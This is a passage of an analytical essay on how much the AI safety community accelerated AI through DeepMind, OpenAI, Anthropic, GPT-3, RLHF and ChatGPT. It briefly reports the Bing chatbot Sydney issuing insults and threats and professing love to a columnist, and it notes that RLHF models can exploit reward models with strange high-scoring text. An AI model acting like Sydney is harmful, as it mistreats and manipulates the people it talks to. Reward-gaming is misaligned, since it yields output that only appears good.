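That delay would have had little direct effect on language models, because DeepMind underrated scaling until about 2019. Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force. DeepMind's larger effect, apart from AlphaGo's influence on Chinese policy, was to provoke the founding of OpenAI. Hagey reports that conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea. Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans, and then helped set up OpenAI as a rival.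 If DeepMind had started two years later, OpenAI might well have started later too. This is the main way Yudkowsky's introduction could have changed when large language models arrived.

### What Open Philanthropy's grant bought

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant instead. It said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, because it wanted a say in how a leading lab approached safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy didn't discuss in its published explanation whether the grant might speed up AI.

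Musk and OpenAI's other original backers had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, although they gave far less. OpenAI has since said that, as a nonprofit, it received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the donations.

In a discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is clearly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors.

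Another commenter replied that research is a matter of luck, and that more money buys more chances. Suppose that each $1 million pays for one experiment with a 1% chance of a result impressive enough to attract a large investor. A lab with $105 million then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵) of at least one success, and a further grant of $30 million raises that to 74%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a grant could matter to a lab that would have existed anyway. The grant would have made almost no difference, though, if the original funders had honored most of their pledges when the money ran low.

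The grant also gave OpenAI credibility among people worried about AI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI was getting the community's endorsement. That endorsement could matter more than the money if it attracted staff. One defender of the grant later estimated that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought AI forward by six months to three years, while the money itself had relatively little effect. The same defender thought most of them would have worked there without the grant.

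### The bet on scaling

GPT-3 is OpenAI's strongest claim to have changed the timing. The table compares it with the largest language models others published in the year before it and some from the two years after. The table leaves out models that use only some of their parameters for each word.

| Published | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
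| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion |
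| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion |

GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but that ratio exaggerates the leap. According to Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Google used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train Meena, the chatbot it described in January 2020. That is about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. In 2016 Google had trained a translation system with roughly 350 times as much compute as the trend for language models at the time, a bigger jump than GPT-3 was. Google was willing to spend far above the trend on a system with an obvious use, while OpenAI spent the money on a general model whose uses nobody knew yet.

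Gwern blamed the other labs' inaction on a lack of belief, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly said that once the data and compute were available, what was missing was "conviction". Even Gwern, who took scaling seriously, had suspected from Meena, T5 and Turing-NLG that returns were starting to diminish. Until GPT-3 provided evidence to the contrary, Gwern had expected that going much beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify.

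A critic replied that year that the other companies did not need a theory of intelligence to keep building bigger models. Nvidia had trained an 8-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. The critic argued that these companies would reach GPT-3's size one paper at a time because bigger models worked better, and that OpenAI's lead was "at best a handful of years". Gwern answered that a handful of years was a large fraction of the time many people now expected before AGI. Both accepted that the delay could have been years.

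### How long would the wait have been?

The growth of earlier models gives a rough estimate of when someone else would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The largest model grew from 1.5 to 17 billion parameters in the year to February 2020, a factor of about 11. At that rate, someone would have reached 175 billion around January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. But much of that growth came from companies overtaking GPT-2, which was fairly small by their standards. Between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, the largest model only doubled in five months. At that slower rate, it would have reached GPT-3's size around June 2021, 13 months after GPT-3. Both dates assume that managers would have kept approving larger training runs before anyone had shown what a model of GPT-3's size could do.

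Cottier estimated in three ways how early GPT-3 was. The average trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level about 25 months later than OpenAI did. But the largest models often used ten times as much compute as the trend, and allowing for this cuts the gap to about 2 months. A researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety lab guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

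0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

Cottier gives a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months but says it should probably be wider. The estimates differ so much that the average depends heavily on the weights. Still, 11 months is close to the estimate based on model sizes.

Cottier's separate estimate of GPT-3's effect on OpenAI's main rivals is shorter. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up language model work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his summary of the same project, concludes that these labs already had the engineers, data and computing power, but were held back because they didn't realize how useful such models were or how predictably they improved. This supports Gwern's diagnosis, but the six-month estimate suggests that the labs would have realized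 this fairly soon without GPT-3.

Gopher is the best evidence for a short wait. In October 2020, when Gwern could find no model larger than Turing-NLG, DeepMind was about two months from finishing Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. It then kept the model private for a year. DeepMind finished Gopher about seven months after GPT-3 was published, which was enough time to copy GPT-3 from scratch, since Meta's whole project to train OPT-175B took 78 days. But Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the lab had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". Gwern was therefore wrong to think that DeepMind had no such work under way.

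Irving's account gives the defense only limited support, because he had come to DeepMind from OpenAI and the team wanted large models for alignment research. The closest known backup for GPT-3 was therefore partly the work of the same community. The account is evidence that DeepMind might have replaced OpenAI within a year, but not that anyone would have done so without that whole community.

Other replacements depended on OpenAI in less obvious ways. Nvidia based Megatron closely on GPT-2, and AI21 Labs and Meta later used Nvidia's code to train their models. In his database, Cottier counts a model as similar to GPT-3 if its developer trained it with comparable or greater compute. He identified nine such models that came before OPT-175B, from developers in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China. This is strong evidence that many organizations could do the work, but nearly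 all of them published their models a year or more after OpenAI had shown it was worthwhile.

Without OpenAI, a training run like GPT-3's would also have become cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million for GPT-3 and Meta about $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. Both figures estimate what the compute cost in practice, so they are higher than estimates that count only the chips' depreciation. Gwern suggested that such projects need enough resources multiplied by enough fanaticism. As the price falls, approving a run takes less fanaticism, so by 2022 a large company could have tried one out of mild curiosity.

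If OpenAI had existed but never trained GPT-3, somebody else would probably have matched it six months to a year later. If OpenAI had never existed, a two-year delay is more plausible, because there would have been no GPT-2 either and Google would have had to persuade itself that such a model was worth training. The estimate based on Google's own history agrees, putting a comparable Google model in about 2022. The delay could have been longer without DeepMind's alignment researchers, but Google was already spending so much on language that a five-year delay is hard to believe.

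### People who would have worked on AI anyway

Good evidence supports the defense's claim that the leading scientists did not need the AI safety community to interest them in AI. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades. Mallaby recounts that when Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued despite expecting political systems to use AI to terrorize people, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Since that expectation did not stop him, he would very likely have kept working even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

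Sutskever helped to build AlexNet three years before OpenAI opened, and he left Google to join it. Gwern names him, Legg, Amodei, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the futurist Hans Moravec among the few who had long expected large neural networks to succeed. Hassabis thought of himself as a scientist who wanted to understand reality as Newton and Einstein had, and Mallaby says he was never part of the crowd that talked about the Singularity.

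But these researchers also needed somewhere to work. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, he would have had more computing power than OpenAI could offer, but he would have had to persuade the company to give him chips, which Noam Shazeer was failing to do. OpenAI gave Sutskever, Amodei and others who shared their belief a budget that skeptical colleagues did not control. Although the researchers did not depend much on the community, it helped put them in an organization that would act on what they believed.

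### How much does one more believer matter?

A defender made a similar point in a 2026 exchange with Richard Ngo, arguing that most machine-learning researchers did not take AGI seriously. The safety community therefore did a fairly small share of all AI capabilities work but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, which, on this account, explains how it helped create the labs. The defender added that taking AGI seriously is now common, so persuading one more person to work on AI safety should speed up AI much less than it used to.

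The effect of each new believer does fall very quickly in a simple model. Suppose that *n* people believe AGI is worth building and each has a 1% chance per year of getting a serious lab started. The average wait for the first lab is 1 / (0.01*n*) years, and one extra believer shortens it by

1 / (0.01*n*) − 1 / (0.01(*n* + 1)) = 1 / (0.01*n*(*n* + 1)).

| Existing believers | Average wait for a lab | Time saved by one more believer |
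|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 87 days |
| 200 | 6 months | 22 hours |
| 2,000 | 18 days | 13 minutes |

With ten times as many believers, each new one matters about a hundred times less, so the defender is probably right about a new recruit today. But the same reasoning makes the accusation about the past more serious, because each believer mattered most when there were few, which was when the community helped found DeepMind and OpenAI. The defender accepted some of this and thought a 2021 prediction that safety researchers would cause quite a bit of acceleration had aged well.

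Ngo objected that the defender's count left out helping to create labs, which he considered capabilities work. If that work is included, he argued, the community did a very significant share of all capabilities work in the past decade. OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for a huge proportion of progress, he said, and were closely tied to safety researchers.

It makes sense to count the founding of a lab, since an organization that trains a model contributes more than the person who tunes it. But the community's share of the work doesn't measure how much later the work would have happened without it. If the community did half of the work and other people would have done that half six months later, removing the community would have delayed the work by six months. Someone using the overdetermination defense can accept that Ngo's count shows the community was deeply involved and still dispute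 how long the replacements would have taken.

Ngo also doubted that the belief had spread as far as it seems. Many researchers now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, and Ngo thinks they will contribute less than the people who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like and draw up the plan that others follow. If only the second group counts, the relevant row of the table may still be the one with 20 or 200 believers. Ngo's example is Anthropic, whose staff take superintelligence and self-improving AI more seriously than most of their rivals. Ngo thinks this helped the company catch up from far behind.

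This is possible, but xAI caught up too, about two years after Musk founded it in 2023. Money, good engineers and a leader to copy may be enough to explain a quick rise. Ngo's claim about who draws up the plan is harder to test, because once everyone is following the plan, we can't see what they would have tried instead.

### Anthropic

Of the three labs, Anthropic has the strongest financial links to the community. Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI with several colleagues and started the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's largest donors. Most of that money came from FTX.

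Schmidt's investment suggests that people outside the community would have funded at least a smaller company, and a team that had built GPT-3 would have appealed to ordinary investors. But the timing of the second round helped. In May 2022, Gwern observed in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that venture investment was becoming scarce and that Anthropic had done well to raise money first. Google and Amazon had both invested by the end of 2023, so without FTX the company might have been short of money for a year or so before richer backers arrived.

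Anthropic's founders already knew how to build GPT-3. A commenter on Cottier's research guessed that they had privately trained an equally good model by mid-2021, about six months after starting the company. OpenAI went on to train GPT-4 without them, so by then it could evidently replace the people who had made its most important model. Few other events in this history test replaceability as directly.

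Anthropic's founding had very little effect on when the models of 2020 to 2022 came out, though a false rumor about its plans may have hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Its effect on later models is harder to judge. Another well-funded lab gave its rivals more reason to hurry, but by 2023 Google, Meta and several Chinese companies were already trying to catch OpenAI. If Anthropic's investors had all refused to fund it in 2021, its founders would probably have stayed at OpenAI or joined one of those companies, and the field would more likely have been delayed by months than by years.

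## Did human-feedback training and the release of ChatGPT change the timing?

Developers had been able to build products on GPT-3 since 2020, but the large companies started racing each other only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics say ChatGPT had this effect partly because it was trained with human feedback (RLHF). If they are right, the AI safety community supplied a technique that helped make large language models commercially successful.

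### How human-feedback training works

Huyen (2023), an engineer who writes about machine learning, calls a newly trained language model a "completion machine". It continues whatever text it receives. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, says in Metacast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that its output looks like random pages from the web. Given a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, as on a page of exam problems. RLHF turns such a model into an assistant in three steps.

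First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and a developer can stop after it.

Next, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and people pick the better of two. Engineers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

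P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the last step the language model practices by reinforcement learning. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some strange texts score well without being good, so engineers subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point. The algorithm maximizes the average of

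*r*(answer) − β × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old),

where *p*_new is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, *p*_old is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. People can also mark down bad answers, whereas training by imitation only gives the model good ones to copy.

### From safety research to a product

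Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI with human feedback in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what a system does, and that more ambitious methods would need the same techniques. By his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered using simulated feedback for the first experiment, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Later in 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the method worked for simulated robots and video games.

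A trial on language models in mid-2017 was not promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who had more faith in language, built a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and it completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe then led the work of adding it to them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT.

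The early history of RLHF counts against the overdetermination defense. In 2017 most of the field thought RLHF wasn't worth trying, and Clancy considers it much less likely that someone else would have discovered an idea like that if the original discoverers hadn't. But RLHF didn't matter commercially for another five years, which gave other people plenty of time to change their minds.

The decision to release ChatGPT was much more sudden. TechYes (2024) reports that the team regarded chatbots as a neglected field with no past successes, and that Meta had just withdrawn one called Galactica after it generated false research. Some people wanted to launch a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development.

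Rumors about Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT when it did, according to a June 2026 Reuters story republished by Inside Retail. OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to release one as quickly as possible, which they did in two weeks. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, early that year, but was holding it back for safety research and didn't launch it until a few months after ChatGPT.

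### How the rest of the industry reacted

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Google's leaders reportedly declared a "code red", and on February 6 Sundar Pichai announced a rival called Bard (Fortune, 2023). Bard ran on LaMDA, the model that Google had kept from the public. Quartz reports that Google gave its staff 100 days to build a competitor. Google later merged its two main AI laboratories and started the Gemini series of models.

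Google's position had been very different in November 2022, four weeks before the release. Asked about letting people generate text and images in bulk without controls, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research there, answered "no, not at this stage" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. ChatGPT's release doesn't fully explain that investment, since the two companies had been negotiating over a similar sum the previous summer. Microsoft was also already working on putting OpenAI's technology into Bing, and some of its executives worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new product. Christiano pointed out that other investors were already funding startups that used language models at billion-dollar valuations. But the large increase in spending on AI chips came after ChatGPT's release.

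OpenAI's own alternative plan gives the best estimate of how long the public would otherwise have waited for something similar. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT, so rushing ChatGPT out gave the public a chatbot of this kind about 15 weeks sooner. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Pichai says that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said this in October 2025, when he had an incentive to present Google as having been nearly ready. Ghahramani's answer from before ChatGPT's release is better evidence, and it suggests a longer wait.

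### Was RLHF responsible for ChatGPT's success?

In early 2023 Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. He conceded that RLHF makes AI more useful but said it was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation worked nearly as well. He argued that as RLHF grew more important, it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it. More generally, he expected safety research to contribute little to capabilities, because few people did it and they were not trying to speed AI up.

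Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could say this just after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He also did not accept that it was overdetermined. He said the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built an RLHF pipeline between the two releases was Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. Habryka put the gap between the releases at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

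Christiano replied that the model had improved in other ways too, and that he thought ChatGPT's form mattered more than its training. OpenAI had designed it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since 2020. He thought they would have noticed anyway, probably with GPT-4. To show that the training mattered less, he compared two models that OpenAI rented to developers. The one trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, was modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training.

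Other participants disagreed about how good the models available before ChatGPT were to use. One had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another said that developers had had access to a model good at following instructions for some time without getting excited, so the interface must have made the difference. Habryka thought the relevant measure was how bad a chatbot's worst responses were, not its average quality, because companies had mostly been afraid of those responses. He thought RLHF was much better than imitation at preventing them.

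They also disagreed about who else would have done it. Christiano named Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert who had turned to language models after GPT-3. He thought Schulman would have built this or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on it if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted an example of an RLHF team whose members had no connection to Christiano's.

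The closest known backup was DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Habryka was therefore wrong if he meant that nobody else had the method. But Irving was a senior author of the Sparrow work, so this backup again came out of the same community.

Habryka's other complaint is harder to answer with dates. He recalled that before ChatGPT, people working on RLHF had justified it partly by saying that it might well not happen without them. They had also told him that the lack of RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercial products, because otherwise companies would already be working on it. Now they were saying that companies would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to come eventually. He said that doing it early was valuable because researchers could move on to harder problems, and that it had little downside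 because AI companies did not yet need it.

That answer is consistent, but it assumes that RLHF came early for research and not for business. The evidence that it wasn't early for business is mixed. During much of 2022, OpenAI sold models that had only supervised training, so a company could do business without RLHF. But ChatGPT, the product that started the race, used RLHF, and nobody has shown that a version without it would have done as well.

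Christiano thought critics were focusing on the wrong thing. He found it more plausible that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models in the first place. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not one of the top ten. He also guessed that this work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

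### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano called this unreasonable until they compared their definitions. Habryka was counting everything that technology companies, startups and governments would spend on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought investment might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation might depend on how well products did. On those assumptions, $50 billion to $125 billion of investment depended on products, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that.

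Against such a large total, Christiano was happy to accept the figure, since it meant an increase of only 2% to 5%. If progress were proportional to investment, an increase of that size lasting one year would save between

0.02 × 52 ≈ 1 week and 0.05 × 52 ≈ 2.6 weeks.

Christiano expected less, under a week, because extra money brings diminishing returns. If total investment rose by 2% to 5% for longer than a year, he guessed that AGI would come one to two weeks sooner. Allowing for the other effects of ChatGPT's release, he estimated that it brought AGI forward by one to four weeks overall.

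Habryka guessed that each dollar of this money would do three to five times as much damage as the average dollar spent on AI, because much of it would go directly toward AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, and Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse. He worried most that Microsoft and Google had entered the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing labs and expected them to make regulation harder.

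Part of the argument was about statistics. Christiano had objected that if Habryka gave every cause this much credit, including GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest, the effects would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain. He later corrected himself in Habryka's favor. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation, its square root, is the typical size of a departure. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their typical sizes don't. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion and a hundred independent causes each typically move it by $10 billion. In billions of dollars, the variance is

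100 × 10² = 10,000 = 100².

The hundred typical effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, because some causes raise investment while others lower it, and most of their effects cancel. Each cause explains 1% of the variance. A single product could therefore have an effect of $10 billion, although the arithmetic isn't evidence that ChatGPT did. The causes in this case also aren't independent, since ChatGPT wouldn't have existed without a model like GPT-3.

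The result depends as much on total AI spending as on the extra $10 billion. Another participant estimated how many people the large technology companies could have hired with that much money and concluded that they would spend closer to $50 billion on AI in 2023. An extra $10 billion would then be 20% of the total, and the simple calculation would give about ten weeks. Epoch AI's estimate that buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 also makes Habryka's total look high.

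Replaceability, which Christiano called "a huge correction term", corrects the estimate in the other direction. He suggested asking how much spending ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how long. If it caused $10 billion a year in extra spending, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 would have caused the same spending 15 weeks later, then the early release added only 10 × 15/52, or about $2.9 billion. With a total of $200 billion, that shortens the timeline by about five days, or 26 days if each dollar counts five times as much.

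These figures are much smaller than Habryka's, but they apply only to a narrow case in which OpenAI existed, had trained GPT-4, and would have released it in March anyway. They don't cover what would have happened if no lab connected to the community had offered the public a chatbot.

### Bing as a test of doing without RLHF

Soon afterward Habryka thought he had found a real example. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a test version of Bing with a chatbot its developers had called Sydney. In long conversations it produced insults and threats, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Roose admitted pushing it out of its comfort zone. According to Fortune (2023), Kevin Scott of Microsoft responded that such provocation led the chatbot further from reality and that the company might limit the length of conversations, which it soon did.

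Gwern suggested that OpenAI had given Microsoft an advanced model but not the human feedback it had spent years collecting, and that Microsoft had rushed the chatbot out with only supervised fine-tuning. Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* describes this as speculation. Gwern's evidence was circumstantial. Microsoft had had little time since ChatGPT's release to build an RLHF system, which is difficult. The chatbot's repetitive text resembled that of an unrefined GPT-3. A Microsoft manager had also described the company's safety work at length, mentioning fine-tuning and filters but never reinforcement learning.

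Habryka saw this as the comparison he needed, because Microsoft had used the next best method and the result was so much worse that he called it "economically unviable". One participant replied that Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA also lacked RLHF and did not repeat themselves in this way. Habryka agreed that poor data might be to blame, but offered to bet that more supervised training would not be enough to fix it.

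Part of the guess was right. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4 (Peters, *The Bing AI bot has been secretly running GPT-4*). People familiar with the two companies later said OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. The evidence on RLHF is less clear. On March 1, Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on the Bing chatbot, mentioned RLHF as one of the differences between its new conversation modes. A later account based on Microsoft sources also described RLHF but did not make clear whether it came before or after the public test.

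Parakhin undermined the comparison in another way in an April 2026 interview with Latent Space. He said his team had worked hard to make Sydney polite but "a little bit edgy", because that draws people in. An earlier version, tested in India, had run on Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing, and users had already complained of gaslighting.

A fair test would change only the training method, but Bing also had a different model, live search results that included articles about its own behavior, a hurried schedule and a deliberately provocative character. A large company's difficulty in shipping a well-behaved chatbot in a hurry is still some evidence for Habryka. But Microsoft kept the product online after shortening its conversations, so "unviable" was too strong. Bing also doesn't show how long another company would have taken to adopt RLHF once it needed it.

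### Did Anthropic hurry its rivals?

Later in 2023, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that a successful, careful AI lab could do a lot of good. Siméon Campos, who founded the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected that such a lab speeds up everyone else. It must also attract investors and staff, which is hard for a company that loudly calls for a slowdown. Karnofsky had a personal stake, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

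Karnofsky agreed that a competitor adds some pressure but thought the effect small in a field with many companies. Campos answered that there were not many. He thought almost nobody except Anthropic offered products close to OpenAI's, and that Google had not been a serious competitor for months. Without Anthropic, he said, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT and then with a simpler GPT-4. He guessed that Anthropic had caused two significant product features and brought AI forward by three to five months, mostly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. He distrusted the argument that others would have done the same, because it leaves out effects such as one lab's success encouraging investors to fund the next.

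Later reporting supports Campos on ChatGPT. His guess of three to five months covers the 15 weeks between the actual release and the alternative OpenAI had considered. The people who described that plan said OpenAI changed it because of Anthropic, but they did not say that Anthropic had changed the date of GPT-4.

Karnofsky's main objection was that releasing a product earlier doesn't necessarily bring forward transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, research would have continued because the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, could have earned just as much, and would have attracted much of the same investment. A later release would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which is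 a drawback for anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down.

Campos replied that the months saved on a product were a lower limit on the total speedup, because the effects of early releases compound. Early releases bring in money and talent sooner, raise demand for chips, and produce AI that helps develop better AI. Karnofsky could not see how three months would grow into more than three. He argued that the same investors and engineers would have arrived before transformative AI anyway, so if all of them came three months early, the whole process should finish three months early.

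Karnofsky is right about a simple shift. If every later investment and discovery happens three months earlier, the end also comes three months earlier. For the gain to grow, the release must also change how fast the field expands. Suppose investment has to rise a hundredfold. If it doubles every year, this takes ln 100 / ln 2, or about 6.6 years. If one more competitor raises the growth to 2.1 times a year, it takes 6.2 years, which saves about five months. Campos mentioned extra investors and competitors, who could speed up growth in this way, but he gave no evidence that the faster growth would last. The field might also lose the gain if it reached the limits of chip production or available money.

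Karnofsky admitted the effect was probably somewhere between two extremes. Investment might depend on how much time has passed since the first burst of public excitement, in which case an early ChatGPT made everything happen sooner. Or it might depend on how good the best available model is, in which case ChatGPT changed little as long as GPT-4 arrived on schedule. He also said he had been much more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022. By 2023 ChatGPT was already out, and he thought another careful lab could add much less to the acceleration.

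## Would a later start have meant a later finish?

If OpenAI had never existed, a model like GPT-3 might well have appeared about two years later. AGI would not necessarily have been delayed as long, because chips would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so a company that started late could have moved faster than OpenAI did. If it could have moved fast enough, the AI safety community may have brought the start of the AI boom forward by years but AGI by only months.

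### Hardware overhang

This argument is usually called hardware overhang, which means computing power that exists but nobody is using for AI yet. *Hardware overhang*, a short entry from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies the term to running AI systems. If plenty of suitable computers already exist when somebody writes the software for the first powerful AI, their owners can switch them to running many copies of it at once. If computing is still expensive at that point, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

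A similar backlog can build up for training. Soon after GPT-3 came out, Andy Jones worried in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that companies could already build far more powerful systems and hadn't realized it. Once a company realized this, it could skip gradual budget increases and go straight to a very large model.

The idea was popular at OpenAI in its early days, according to a comment by Paul Christiano on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Staff argued that if AI developed slowly, people would end up building it when they could scale it up explosively. Christiano thought in hindsight that this effect was real. He also described a common view that hardware, and deep learning research outside OpenAI, largely determine when risky AI arrives. But he believed that OpenAI had sped AI up meaningfully and had not adequately considered the downside.

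In 2023 Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the whole timeline forward by only half a year, because chips, investment and the training of new researchers also take time. He guessed that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the field would have reached its 2023 level in about 2018, five years early.

### A ten-year head start

The longest public argument about this took place on LessWrong in 2023, just after Lightcone, Habryka's organization, closed an office in Berkeley for people working on extinction risk and related causes. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and seemed to have had a large effect on when AGI would arrive. One reader asked whether "large" meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade.

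The reader accepted that the three labs' vision of AGI had made expensive experiments respectable, and that this might have started serious work as much as ten years early. The reader still expected a world without that head start to reach AGI less than four years after ours. Video games would still have produced powerful graphics cards, though probably with fewer of the circuits that Nvidia added for neural networks. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until one of them got a good result and persuaded investors. Progress would then have been very fast, because none of the easy improvements would have been made yet.

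The reader thought a later start could have meant a later finish if progress had depended on a long chain of insights, each needing the one before, because a late starter would have had to work through the same chain. But the reader thought AI had advanced mostly through trial and error and through designs that better hardware made possible, so researchers could have made up the lost work quickly.

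Habryka agreed that a decade was too much, and gave only about a 3% chance that the community had sped AI up by more than that. But he did not think AGI arriving soon was "particularly overdetermined", and he expected the date to depend quite a bit on details.

Someone else in the thread had assumed a speed-up of 10 to 40 years. A reply argued that unless hardware stopped improving, computing would become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try the labs' approach. The price trend supports this. If compute per dollar grows 37% a year, the cost of GPT-4's training run would fall from $40 million to about $1.7 million in ten years. It is hard to believe that nobody would have spent that much. But this only limits the wait to about ten years, which still allows for a speed-up of five.

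### A simple model of catching up

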